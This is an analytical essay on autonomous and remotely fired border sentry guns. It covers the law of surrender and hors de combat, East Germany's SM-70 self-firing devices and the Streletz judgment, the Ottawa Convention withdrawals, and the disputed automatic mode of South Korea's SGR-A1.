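# Autonomous and remotely fired guns at borders: how they decide to fire and how they should treat surrender

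## What an armed border sentry does and which law applies

A sentry gun is a fixed weapon that uses sensors to find and aim at targets. Several states have put such guns, or guns that a soldier fires from a distance, on borders where soldiers used to stand watch. East Germany hung devices on its border fence that went off when someone disturbed a wire, South Korea developed armed sentry robots for its border with North Korea, and Israel fires guns around the Gaza Strip from control rooms. These weapons appeal to armies because sensors don't need sleep and a soldier in a control room is much harder to shoot than one at a fence.

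These weapons differ mostly in how they are aimed and fired. With some, a soldier aims and fires by remote control. With others, software does everything up to the shot, and in a few designs it can also fire. The person facing the gun usually cannot tell which kind it is, although his chances of preventing a shot by halting, answering or raising his hands depend on it.

### From detection to fire

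When a man walks towards a guarded fence at night, sensors detect him first. Radar registers movement, buried sensors register footsteps, and a thermal camera shows a warm body against colder ground. These signals trigger an alarm and give his direction and perhaps his distance, but they don't identify him. Guards have little to do at this stage, but somebody chose beforehand how sensitive the alarm should be. If it is too sensitive, deer set it off and the guards learn to ignore it, but if it is not sensitive enough, it misses a man who crawls.

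Software then compares the shape and movement in the image with patterns of people, animals and vehicles, and attaches a label. For a human, the label can record little more than "person". Maya Brehm wrote in *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note for the British non-profit Article 36, that sensors capture contours, features or gestures that stand in for a human being, and that even detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target. A guard who looks at the image can add some of the missing information, for instance that the figure is carrying a child.

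The software then tracks the man by linking one image to the next and predicting where he will be. It keeps the camera on him, and often the barrel too. A rangefinder measures the distance and a computer corrects the aim. The gun may now be pointing at him although nobody has decided anything. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider it much less troubling when a machine tracks a target that a human has already identified than when a machine finds the target and hands the tracking to a human. In the second case, the human starts from the machine's classification of who counts as a target.

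A sentry would now issue a challenge, meaning a spoken warning or a demand for a password. A loudspeaker can play a recorded challenge or carry a soldier's live voice. Hearing the reply is harder because it takes a microphone and either speech recognition or a person listening. The man may also not understand the language, or may not hear the challenge over the wind.

If the person keeps walking, the soldier at the screen or an officer the soldier calls must authorise force, unless a rule written earlier already does, such as "fire on any person inside the strip after two warnings". Under such a rule, the last human judgement may have been made months before, by someone who did not know who would come.

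A warning shot is useful only if somebody interprets the response to it. The person warned may stop, run, turn back or drop to the ground, and someone who drops in terror has much the same outline as someone who lies down to shoot. If aimed fire follows, something has to end it, a step easily left out of descriptions of these weapons. A gun set to fire for as long as it tracks a target would keep firing at a wounded person.

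Armed forces divide targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood use these steps to identify where autonomy enters. The steps don't include a challenge or a warning shot, which are part of guard duty, so an army that builds a sentry gun from ordinary targeting technology has to add them deliberately.

### In the loop and on the loop

A remote weapon station is a gun on a powered mount, fitted with cameras. A soldier finds the target on a screen, aims the gun and presses the trigger. With a human in the loop, sensors and software can find the target and aim, but the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so it could still fire if the operator stepped away.

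All of these arrangements can use the same camera, motors, computer and barrel. They may differ in a software setting that makes the fire command wait for a keystroke, in the wiring of the firing circuit, or only in a standing order. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describe autonomy as a function that builders can add to different platforms. This makes official assurances hard to check, because a photograph of the turret doesn't show the setting and an army can change its policy overnight without buying a new weapon.

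Speed is a weaker reason for automatic fire at a border fence than elsewhere. Ships carry guns that fire automatically because an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond. A person walking towards a fence takes more than a minute to cover a hundred metres, which is usually long enough for a soldier to look at a screen. Manpower and fatigue are better reasons for automation at a border, but they support automatic detection more than automatic fire. Requiring a person to approve each shot does not guarantee judgement, because an operator who has seen the software be right hundreds of times may approve the next request without really looking.

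### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most governments and campaigners use some version of a broad definition. Lundgren and Wood take the US Department of Defense's 2023 definition as the model. It covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a sentry gun with a human on the loop counts as autonomous. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, and Lundgren and Wood point out that even landmines meet it. They think it is too broad for most purposes, but good enough as a base to which lawyers and engineers can add details.

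Some definitions are narrower. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no sentry gun comes close to doing. This allowed the ministry to say in the same document that it had no fully autonomous weapons. It has since softened the wording. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must be an artificial agent able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Their definition allows such a weapon to have a human in, on or out of the loop.

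A United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on the matter. Its *Rolling text* (2025) described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The version the group adopted in September 2026 adds, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, that the engagement "results in loss of life". According to a UN transcript, the chair said that the definition covers any system with the capability. A gun with an automatic mode would then seem to count even on nights when a soldier approves every shot. The chair also distinguished a group of targets that personnel have picked out themselves, such as one particular formation, from a class within which the machine chooses, and "anyone who enters the strip" is such a class.

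The definition is not yet part of any treaty. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch credits the group's report with affirming that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, but regrets that states cut the report's references to predictability and reliability. In November 2026, governments gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), governments left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

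### The legal minimum in war

Until then, the general rules on attacks apply. Their fullest statement is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), a 1977 treaty that covers wars between states. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so the rules also apply to a gun that only guards a fence.

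Article 41 forbids attacks on people who are hors de combat (out of the fight). The ban applies if the attacker has noticed their condition or if, in the circumstances, it "should be recognized". A person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because he is wounded, sick or unconscious. In each case, he must also commit no hostile act and not try to escape.

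The words "should be recognized" matter a great deal for a gun with nobody beside it, because they mean an attacker cannot defend himself simply by saying he did not notice. They don't specify whose view of the circumstances counts. A soldier in a watchtower might have seen raised hands that a coarse thermal image did not show. If the image is the standard, an army can reduce its duties by buying worse cameras. Judging the gun against a competent sentry at the same post fits the article's purpose better, though the text does not settle the question.

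Some states, including Israel and the United States, have not joined the Protocol. Customary law, which arises from the practice of states rather than from treaties, still binds them. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, quote the relevant rule, number 47 in a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and note that it also applies in civil wars. The rule's list of protected people is nearly the same as the Protocol's. But its opening sentence covers only persons "who are recognized as hors de combat", and a government outside the Protocol could try to argue from this wording that its duty is narrower.

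Surrender has no fixed form. The ICRC's online casebook mentions raised hands, discarded weapons and a white flag, but Jasutis and colleagues warn that several states treat the flag only as a request to talk. The person surrendering must make the intention absolutely clear, and the other side must then cease fire immediately. The American manual adds that accepting the surrender must be feasible, which it is not for the crew of an attacking aircraft. Failing to accept a surrender is harder to justify at a border post with soldiers within reach.

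Michael Cottier, in a legal commentary that the Case Matrix Network quotes, explains that the ban on attacking a person who surrenders covers the interval between laying down arms and coming into the enemy's power. That interval may be long when someone surrenders in front of a remote gun. If the nearest patrol is half an hour away, the person has to stand there until it arrives, and the gun must not fire at them during that time.

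Article 40 prohibits denial of quarter, which is ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or conducting hostilities on that basis. An army can violate the last part without anyone giving such an order. Suppose it switches on a gun that shoots anyone who enters a strip, and neither a person nor the software can hold fire for someone who surrenders. A lawyer could fairly argue that the army is conducting hostilities on the basis that nobody survives. The army's defenders would reply that an artillery shell cannot accept a surrender either, but that argument is weaker when the gun has had the person surrendering on camera the whole time.

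Article 57 requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor specially protected, and choose means that keep harm to civilians low. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that they were wrong. With an automatic gun, much of this work is done earlier, by whoever sets the zone and the rules of fire, and the duty to suspend means little unless someone is watching. Article 50 presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but Article 41 contains no such presumption for a doubtful surrender.

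This minimum does not include the challenge. Article 57 requires advance warning, where circumstances permit, of attacks that may affect the civilian population, but it does not require a sentry to call out to an enemy soldier before shooting. However, Brehm notes a continuing dispute over whether armies may attack enemy soldiers at any time.

The law also restricts what the person at the fence may do. Article 37 prohibits perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing his trust in legal protection, for example by pretending to surrender. Camouflage and decoys remain lawful. The ban protects people who surrender honestly, because soldiers who have met false surrenders stop trusting real ones. Jasutis and colleagues report that after Iraqis pretending to surrender ambushed US Marines in 2003, American soldiers became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not behave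 correctly while surrendering.

In peacetime, a border falls instead under the human-rights rules for law enforcement, which allow police and guards to use lethal force only as a last resort against a threat to life. During a war, both sets of rules can apply at the same fence, because armed forces increasingly carry out law-enforcement operations alongside combat (ICRC, *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts in 2015*, 2015).

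### Why borders are a special setting

Kayser and Pletsch give several reasons why automatic guns that shoot down missiles have caused little controversy. The guns stay in one place, so the user knows roughly where the fire will go. The user is close by and notices when the surroundings change. The targets, projectiles in the sky, are simple to describe. A border gun is also fixed in place, and its owner can map every arc of fire, fence the ground, put up signs and expect few visitors. But its operator may be many kilometres away, and its target is a person whose legal status can change with what he does.

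Brehm warns that people inside a danger zone may have to show that they are not targets, even though the law expects the attacker to establish that they are. Closing off a strip and keeping it empty makes this shift tempting, because the guards come to treat presence there as proof of hostility.

The people who do turn up may be soldiers, smugglers, refugees or defectors. A soldier on a raid is a lawful target in wartime until he surrenders. A smuggler is a criminal but also a civilian. A refugee is a civilian too, and may not realise that he is expected to surrender. A defector is the hardest case because he may be an enemy soldier, in uniform and perhaps still armed, who approaches the gun to surrender. He has good reason to hide until the last moment, since his own side may shoot him if it sees him leaving.

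## The self-firing devices on the inner German border

East Germany (the German Democratic Republic, or GDR) aimed its border weapons at its own citizens. Millions had left for the West by August 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall and began laying mines along its border with West Germany. From about 1971, border troops also fixed the SM-70 to the border fence. This was a mine mounted above the ground, though its popular name, *Selbstschussanlage* ("self-firing device"), led many people in the West to picture an automatic gun. In *Verwundet geborgen*, a study of what happened to wounded fugitives, Schmole (2015) explains that wires set off the charge when somebody touched the fence. The explosion threw steel fragments across the East German side.

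Chronik der Mauer, an online chronicle of the Berlin Wall, puts the number of devices at about 60,000. They covered roughly 440 kilometres of a border almost 1,400 kilometres long, mostly in the countryside. None hung on the Berlin Wall, where guards did the shooting. The wires were so sensitive that birds, deer, snow and strong wind set off many charges. Because the wires fired the devices directly, guards had no chance to dismiss a false alarm.

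The wire combined detection and firing in one mechanical step, so nobody could challenge a person before the device fired. Officers had chosen the stretch of fence and soldiers had strung the wires, perhaps years earlier, and nobody made any further decision about the person who touched one. That person could not surrender by raising their hands, because the device would fire anyway. Someone who had decided to give up could still set it off by brushing against a wire while turning back.

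Buried mines also had the defect of going off before soldiers challenged the person fleeing. Horst Trampler lost his lower left leg to one in August 1964 while fleeing with two of his children. Schmole writes that about a quarter of an hour after the explosion, Trampler heard border soldiers shouting that he must report himself or they would shoot.

### The dead and wounded

There is no reliable separate death toll for the SM-70. In *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze*, an article on attempts to count the border's dead, Hertle and Sälter report that Berlin prosecutors could prove 33 deaths from buried mines and SM-70s together. The prosecutors attributed 50 deaths after August 1961 to shooting or other violence by guards on the same border, excluding Berlin. Mines and SM-70s therefore caused about two in five of the proven killings there. The real numbers are probably higher, because the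 prosecutors counted only deaths they could trace to an act of violence.

Mines also injured 253 people, 101 of them border soldiers. Some of these soldiers were presumably laying or maintaining the mines. Pressure or a pull set off these weapons, whether or not the person was a soldier.

The European Court of Human Rights judgment in *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) describes several deaths from fragmentation mines, which included the SM-70. Hans-Friedrich Franck, 26, reached West Germany in January 1973 and died there of his wounds. In July 1974, Wolfgang Vogler, 25, lay wounded for twenty minutes before guards dragged him to a lorry. He reached a hospital two hours later and died there. A survivor, Holger Weck, told a German court that he had lain injured for an hour and a half before anyone took him to hospital.

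Unlike the SM-70, a human guard could choose to miss, and in 1962 Willy Brandt, then mayor of West Berlin, publicly urged the border guards to do so. Guards were not necessarily more merciful, however. In December 1984 they shot Michael-Horst Schmidt in the back as he climbed the Berlin Wall, and their superiors congratulated them.

### How the device came to light and why it went

East Germany denied that the SM-70 existed, and people in the West knew little about how it worked. Michael Gartenschläger, a craftsman living in West Germany, set out to prove that it existed and show what it did. He had spent ten years in East German prisons before West Germany bought his freedom in 1971. In late March 1976, he and his helpers set off one device from a safe distance, according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70*, which presents a file of the East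 German secret police (the Stasi). On 30 March they returned and took another from the fence. The Stasi learned of this only some days later.

Gartenschläger took a second device in April. When he came back for a third on 30 April, a Stasi squad shot him dead. By then West German experts had an intact SM-70 to examine, and the official denial was no longer believable.

On 5 October 1983 the East German leader, Erich Honecker, announced that East Germany would remove the devices. Chronik der Mauer attributes the decision to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons that was about to bind East Germany. The convention's Protocol II forbids the use of mines, booby-traps and similar devices against civilians in all circumstances. The convention entered into force for East Germany that December, which fits this explanation. Money and reputation probably mattered as well. East Germany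 was short of Western currency, West Germany wanted the devices removed, and Honecker thought they were expensive and bad for the country's image.

Border troops removed the last SM-70s by the end of 1984 and the buried mines by July 1985. A fragmentation mine killed Frank Mater, aged 20, in March 1984, more than five months after the removal was announced. The guards' orders stayed the same until the Wall fell in November 1989.

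### The leaders' defence and the Strasbourg judgment

After reunification, German courts tried the people who had run the border as well as the guards who had fired. Heinz Kessler had been East Germany's defence minister, Fritz Streletz his deputy, and Egon Krenz the last Communist Party leader to head the state. The courts convicted all three of intentional homicide as indirect principals, meaning people who commit a crime by causing others to act. Their sentences ran from five and a half to seven and a half years. The cases against Kessler and Streletz included deaths caused by mines. Krenz's conviction covered only shootings, and he argued that the leadership had decided to remove the mines and self-firing devices before he joined its defence council in 1983.

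The three men complained to the European Court of Human Rights under a rule that forbids punishing anyone for an act that was not a crime at the time. They said that East German law had allowed the border regime. The State Borders Act of 1982 permitted the use of firearms to prevent a serious crime, and the criminal code counted some illegal crossings as serious, such as crossing with others. East Germany had never prosecuted the men. They added that most states restrict access to their borders and let guards fire at people who ignore a warning.

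This last argument might excuse a guard who had called out first, but it did little to justify a device triggered by a wire. The 1982 act required a shouted warning or a warning shot, unless only aimed fire could avert an imminent danger. It also prohibited firing at people who looked like children and required first aid for the wounded. An earlier police law contained much the same rules. Nobody could follow these rules with an SM-70 or a buried mine. In September 1976, two boys who had run away from a children's home walked into a border minefield at night and both suffered fragment wounds, although a guard who saw that they were children would have had to hold his fire.

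The Court based its answer on the wider principles of East German law. Under the act, firearms were the most extreme measure, and guards were supposed to preserve life where possible. The people who died were unarmed, threatened nobody and often carried nothing more than a ladder, so their crossings did not meet the code's definition of a serious crime. The leaders had undermined their own published law with secret orders to arrest or "annihilate" anyone who crossed. The Court held that such a practice could not be called law, and that its creators could not claim to be surprised when a court punished them.

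The judges objected to the "automatic and indiscriminate effect" of the mines and self-firing devices. They found that using these weapons, together with the categorical orders to the guards, flagrantly violated rights in East Germany's own constitution and breached the country's international obligations. The Court described the right to life as "the supreme value in the hierarchy of human rights". European human-rights law allows force that is absolutely necessary to defend someone from violence, make a lawful arrest or put down a riot, but the judges found that none of these exceptions applied to killing people who only wanted to leave. They ruled unanimously that the convictions were lawful.

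It is debatable how far this applies to a modern sentry gun. The Court condemned the devices and the shooting orders in the same sentence, so it never had to decide whether automatic fire alone would have been enough. The Court also called the devices indiscriminate, and the maker of a gun with cameras could admit that the gun fires automatically but deny that it fires indiscriminately. The case did not involve armed intruders, a state of war or a device that gave a warning.

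The judges also left open whether the leaders had committed crimes against humanity, because the convictions stood without that finding. One judge, Loucaides, wrote separately that the leaders had committed such crimes. In July 1984, while the devices were still being removed, Sir Vincent Evans, a British member of the United Nations Human Rights Committee, had argued that international law reserved the death penalty for the most serious crimes and that crossing a frontier could never be one. He called killing someone for it "a summary execution, without trial".

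### The Ottawa Convention and the states that left it

The protocol that East Germany accepted forbids directing mines at civilians but allows armies to use them against soldiers. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 applies whoever the target is. It outlaws the production, use, storage and transfer of "victim-activated" anti-personnel mines, as Abramson (2026) explains in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The convention defines these as mines designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact.

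The ban does not cover a charge that a soldier sets off by command. The American Claymore throws fragments in one direction, as the SM-70 did. A member state may use it if a soldier watches the target and works the firing switch, but not if a trip wire sets it off. The SM-70 would have been illegal under this rule, but it had been gone for more than a decade when states agreed on the treaty.

Five states on Russia's border have now left the convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025. Brussels Signal (2025) gives the withdrawal dates as 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland, after the six months' notice the convention requires. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

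All five governments pointed to the growing military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs cited defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment" and promised to keep supporting the treaty's humanitarian goals in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025). Lithuania planned to start producing mines with Finland in early 2026.

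These governments are preparing for an invading army, whose soldiers are lawful targets in war, whereas East Germany used mines in peacetime against civilians who were leaving. The difference in purpose matters a great deal legally and morally, but a mine that a Finnish or Polish soldier lays against an invasion can still kill a refugee, or a Russian deserter on his way to surrender.

South Korea never joined the convention. It says it needs mines to slow a North Korean attack, and it keeps minefields in and around the Demilitarized Zone, the buffer strip between the two countries. It has accepted a later version of Protocol II, which restricts anti-personnel mines without banning them, for example by requiring fences and warning signs around many minefields. Weapons set off by their victims are therefore already common on that border. A supporter of sentry guns could argue that a gun that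 can broadcast a warning would be better than a minefield. That argument would be reasonable if the guns replaced the mines, but much less so if the army added the guns and kept the mines.

### How far a sentry gun resembles a mine

A gun set to fire at anyone who enters a strip works much like a longer-range mine, because the person's arrival sets it off. A gun that needs a soldier's approval for each shot is closer to a command-fired Claymore. A gun with a human on the loop is harder to classify, but the logic of the Ottawa Convention would group it with mines, since the victim's approach starts the firing and the soldier can only interrupt it.

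The convention almost certainly does not cover such guns. It defines a mine as an exploding munition placed on, under or near the ground, and a gun that fires bullets fits that definition poorly. The convention can serve only as a model, which is how campaigners use it in the current treaty talks.

The comparison is weakest on what the weapon can detect. A trip wire registers only a pull, while a camera may record a child, a stretcher or raised hands. A gun can also have a loudspeaker, and its owner can switch the gun off or make it wait for a soldier's decision. These features make restraint possible. They also make it harder to excuse firing on someone who is surrendering, because the law of war protects a person whose surrender an attacker should have recognised. An army can say that nobody could have seen a man surrendering in an unwatched minefield, but it will struggle to say so if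 its own gun filmed him with his hands up.

Defenders of automatic guns can still draw some support from mines. Mines cannot accept a surrender, yet governments did not treat them as illegal for that reason and needed a special treaty to ban them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow discusses mines in his argument about machines and surrender. But people tolerated mines partly because they were crude, and nobody could expect a pressure plate to detect a white flag. It is doubtful that the same tolerance should extend to a weapon whose makers advertise how good its sensors are.

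The main humanitarian complaint against mines is that they stay in the ground and maim farmers and children long after a war has ended. This hardly applies to a gun, because it needs power, ammunition and maintenance, and its owner can remove it. In other respects a gun is more dangerous. An SM-70 could explode only once, and its fragments were most lethal within about 25 metres. Someone who saw the fence and turned back before reaching the wires was safe from it. A gun can hit people hundreds of metres away, fire again at someone who is already wounded, and track someone who is running back.

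## South Korea's sentry guns: the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II

South Korea's land border is about 250 kilometres long, and North Korea's army has about twice as many soldiers as South Korea's. South Korean conscripts watch the four-kilometre-wide Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between the two countries day and night. In 2003 the South Korean government began funding a machine to take over some of this watching. Samsung Techwin, then part of the Samsung group, developed it with Korea University and had prototypes in 2006. They named it the SGR-A1, and Samsung later marketed it as the SGR-1. Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, completed a heavier gun, the Super aEgis II, in 2010. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found only three models of sentry gun in the world, these two and an Israeli one.

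The SGR-A1 became a stock example in the debate about killer robots, although little reliable information about it is public. The South Korean military kept the details secret, the manufacturer's statements conflict with some press reports, and later writers often copied earlier ones.

### Sensors, weapons and price

The SGR-A1 stands about 1.2 metres high and weighs 117 kilograms. Samsung Techwin's *Intelligent Surveillance & Security Systems*, a sales brochure that was online in 2015, describes two independent sets of cameras. The first set, a low-light camera and a thermal camera, continuously scans the ground. The second, a low-light camera with a lamp and a laser rangefinder, follows a single target that either the software or the operator can choose. Kumagai (2007) reports in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* that the software uses pattern recognition to distinguish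 people from animals and objects.

Samsung was mainly selling a surveillance system, and its brochure offers the gun as an optional extra. Radar and cameras find an intruder, and a "strike team" goes out to meet him. The operator can fire the gun to hold the intruder back until the team arrives, so soldiers who could accept a surrender would already be on their way.

The usual weapon was the K3, a South Korean light machine gun, and the mount could also take a 40 mm grenade launcher. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reports that the Commerce Ministry, when it presented the robot, said the gun could also fire rubber bullets. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* also describes an acoustic device with a tone strong enough to make people nauseous and drop to the ground.

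Published detection ranges differ by a factor of two or more. The ministry claimed that the robot could tell people from vehicles at 1.2 miles (about two kilometres) by day and at half that distance by night. Robotic Systems Blog's *A Border Patrol Automated and Armed* (2007) gave a range of up to four kilometres for distinguishing humans. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, put the range at two miles by day and one by night. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of detection, because a thermal camera can register a warm spot from much farther away than software can classify it as a person. But the ministry and the blog both described recognising people, so one of them may have quoted a best case or the range of a later version.

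The difference affects how much time the guards have. Velez-Green gives the machine gun's range as 800 metres. A person the cameras detect at four kilometres would need almost 40 minutes to walk within range of the gun, but someone they detect at one kilometre on a dark night would need less than three. Hills and trees would shorten both times.

The sensors may also have worked badly in the field. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), published on a military commentary site, reported that South Korea had tested sensors and armed robots on the border for a year, until autumn 2007, and had then halted its plans to replace human guards. According to the article, the sensors had failed to detect refugees and North Korean soldiers trying to cross. The site named no source, so the evidence is thin, but sensor failures would explain why the army was still running trials in 2010, although early press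 reports had predicted that the guns would be in place within months.

Reference works often give a price of $200,000. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) reported 400 million won, then about $330,000, for the unit the army had installed that June. A defence ministry spokesman said the unit combined two robots, so each may have cost less than $200,000. IFSEC Global, however, gave a price of around £200,000 for the SGR-1 alone.

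### The password challenge

The SGR-A1 was supposed to automate the password check that armies have long used to let their own patrols back in at night. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study from California Polytechnic State University, explain that the gun doesn't need to separate friend from foe, because anyone who enters the DMZ is presumed to be an enemy. In the usual account, the gun then demands a password and checks the reply by speech recognition. If the person doesn't give the right password within a short time, the gun can sound an alarm or fire rubber bullets or live rounds.

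It is hard to know how much of this the gun really did. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* and other reference entries describe the procedure in almost identical words, which suggests they share a source. They list the three responses without explaining what determines which one is used. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* reported no sign that the gun could give a warning before it fired, and said it seemed to have neither speakers nor microphones. Samsung's brochure does list a loudspeaker through which guards can warn people from a distance, but it doesn't mention a password.

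Even if it worked perfectly, a password would identify only people on the guards' own side. A North Korean commando, a defector and a lost farmer would all fail, and so would a South Korean soldier who had forgotten the word or whose voice didn't carry. A human sentry who hears the wrong answer can ask something else, or tell the stranger to put down his weapon and wait.

Army Technology, citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, described the procedure for the 2010 trial. Heat and motion detectors alerted a command centre, and an operator tried to identify the intruder through the gun's cameras and audio link. If this failed, the gun could be ordered to open fire. A human was in the loop, but there was still a presumption of hostility, because failing to identify someone was grounds for shooting. Such a rule protects the person at the fence much less than one that requires the operator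 to see a threat first.

Velez-Green, then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defends the presumption. He argues that the DMZ is so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it, and that most North Korean refugees travel through China, Laos and Thailand. But South Korean farmers live in Daeseong-dong, a village in the southern half of the zone. His claim about refugees also allows for some who cross the DMZ directly, and the test that StrategyPage described would not have counted missed refugees as a failure if the army had expected none.

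A man in the middle of a minefield at night could have come either to fight or to defect. An army could argue that he is almost certainly not a civilian, and it may often be right, but that doesn't show which he intends.

### Raised hands and dropped weapons

A defector doesn't know the password, so his best chance is for the gun or its operator to recognise his surrender. Several accounts say the SGR-A1 can do this. SIPRI writes that it can reportedly recognise arms held high, and Velez-Green gives the example of a person who drops his weapon and raises his hands. Gizmodo's *Robotic Sentry Shoots and Laughs at You* describes a speaker that calls on people to surrender before the gun fires.

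The most concrete evidence is a 2007 photograph, which Human Rights Watch (2012) published with a caption identifying it as a test of the robot with a surrendering enemy soldier. The soldier was acting, and he presumably knew which gesture the engineers were waiting for. The photograph cannot show whether the software recognised the gesture or an operator saw it on a screen, and one staged surrender would reveal little about how reliably others would be recognised.

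None of these accounts gives a figure for how accurately the gun recognizes surrender. A useful test would report both misses, when the gun fails to detect a surrender, and false alarms, when it detects one that isn't there, with separate results for different distances, for night and fog, and for people in thick winter coats. Samsung's brochure promotes the gun's tracking, aim and performance in bad weather but doesn't mention surrender. The company would have had some reason to print good results, but the brochure was also meant for managers of airports, pipelines and historic sites, who would not have been looking for that feature.

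The accounts also omit what the gun did after it recognised a surrender, such as whether it would still hold fire if the person's arms sank from tiredness or he turned to look for the patrol. If an operator controlled the trigger, the software may only have put a label on the screen, which the operator could have ignored. A guard who used the acoustic device as a warning could also prevent the surrender he wanted, because someone knocked to the ground by the tone may be unable to stand up and raise his hands.

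Human Rights Watch's *Case Against Killer Robots* (2012) argues that a robot cannot tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter because it cannot understand intentions. This objection applies less to raised hands, because they are an agreed sign of surrender and software may be able to recognise the shape. Someone who freezes or runs away in panic gives no agreed sign, and a gun programmed to treat everyone as hostile has no basis for making an exception.

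### The dispute over automatic fire

Lin and colleagues wrote their study for the US Office of Naval Research, and later writers have relied on it heavily. They state that either a soldier can fire the gun manually or the robot can fire "in fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". Elsewhere they list autonomous firing among the South Korean system's abilities, but they cite no source for either statement.

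Velez-Green also cites Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team and told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers that the robot was able to decide, since otherwise Yoo would not have needed to say that it shouldn't. This reads a lot into the word "should", because an engineer could say the same thing to explain why his team had left out automatic fire.

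Samsung denied that the gun had an automatic mode. In 2007 the company told *Popular Science* that a person had to use a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". In 2013 a Samsung manager and Lieutenant Colonel Kang Moon Ho, a South Korean military spokesman, gave the same answer to the Tribune-Review, an American newspaper, for its investigation *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*. The newspaper also reported that, according to experts, an operator could hack into the robot and let it make lethal decisions itself.

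A patent casts some doubt on these denials. *Automatic shooting mechanism and robot having the same* (Son and Ko, 2011) describes a sentry robot capable of "remote shooting and unmanned shooting". Its mechanism can also switch from safe to firing mode either by remote control or unmanned. Because the patent lists remote and unmanned shooting separately, "unmanned" seems to mean more than a soldier pressing a button in a bunker. The Firearm Blog names Samsung Techwin as the patent's owner, and the patent came only months after Huh's denial. However, companies patent many things they never build, and inventors have good reason to describe every possible use.

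Velez-Green lists the BBC, NBC, *The Atlantic* and the roboticist Ronald Arkin among those who reported that the SGR-A1 had an automatic function, but he doesn't show that any of them examined the gun or had a source of their own. The number of such reports therefore doesn't settle the dispute. Korea Peace Now (2020), a peace campaign, was still writing that "various sources confirmed" the gun's ability to act by itself. SIPRI makes the opposite claim, that the gun could only alert an operator, who then took control, but the source it cites for this is an article about the Israeli gun.

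Velez-Green admits that nobody can be sure whether the gun has an automatic mode. He adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have acknowledged one, because the gun had already brought them so much bad press. He may be right about their motives, but this reasoning makes the claim impossible to refute, because no denial could count as evidence against it.

Samsung's engineers had probably worked out how to make the SGR-A1 fire by itself, which was a small step because the gun already found targets, aimed and fired on an electrical command. There is no good evidence that South Korean soldiers ever used it that way. Under the United Nations experts' draft definition, though, even an unused automatic mode might make the gun an autonomous weapon.

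### Would such a gun deter a war?

Velez-Green argues that a fixed gun on the Korean border would make war less likely, whereas many opponents of autonomous weapons fear that states will go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. In his view, leaders start wars when they expect to gain something and think they have a good chance of winning. A stronger defence lowers that chance and so makes both invasions and small raids less attractive.

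Velez-Green then compares three ways of defending the line. Human sentries get tired, bored and frightened. A gun with a human in the loop improves on them because its sensors don't tire and its operators can work far from the fighting. But one operator may have to look after several guns, and cannot approve every shot in time if attackers come in waves or cross at many places at once. A sniper may also escape before the operator approves the shot. Velez-Green concludes that a gun with a human on the loop, which fires unless somebody stops it, would be the strongest deterrent. Seoul is only 35 miles south of the zone, so the defenders have little ground to give up while they wait for reinforcements.

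The Register had already pointed out a military weakness in this kind of argument. A fixed post with a light machine gun is an easy target for an infantry company's heavier weapons, and even easier for tanks, artillery and aircraft. North Korea would presumably use some of these before sending waves of soldiers forward. The guns would then serve mainly as a tripwire, since their destruction would show that an attack had begun. Soldiers arguably make a better tripwire, because a government has more reason to expect retaliation for killing fifty soldiers than for destroying fifty guns.

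The guns are more likely to survive a small raid, but automatic fire adds less in that case because an operator can handle a few infiltrators on foot.

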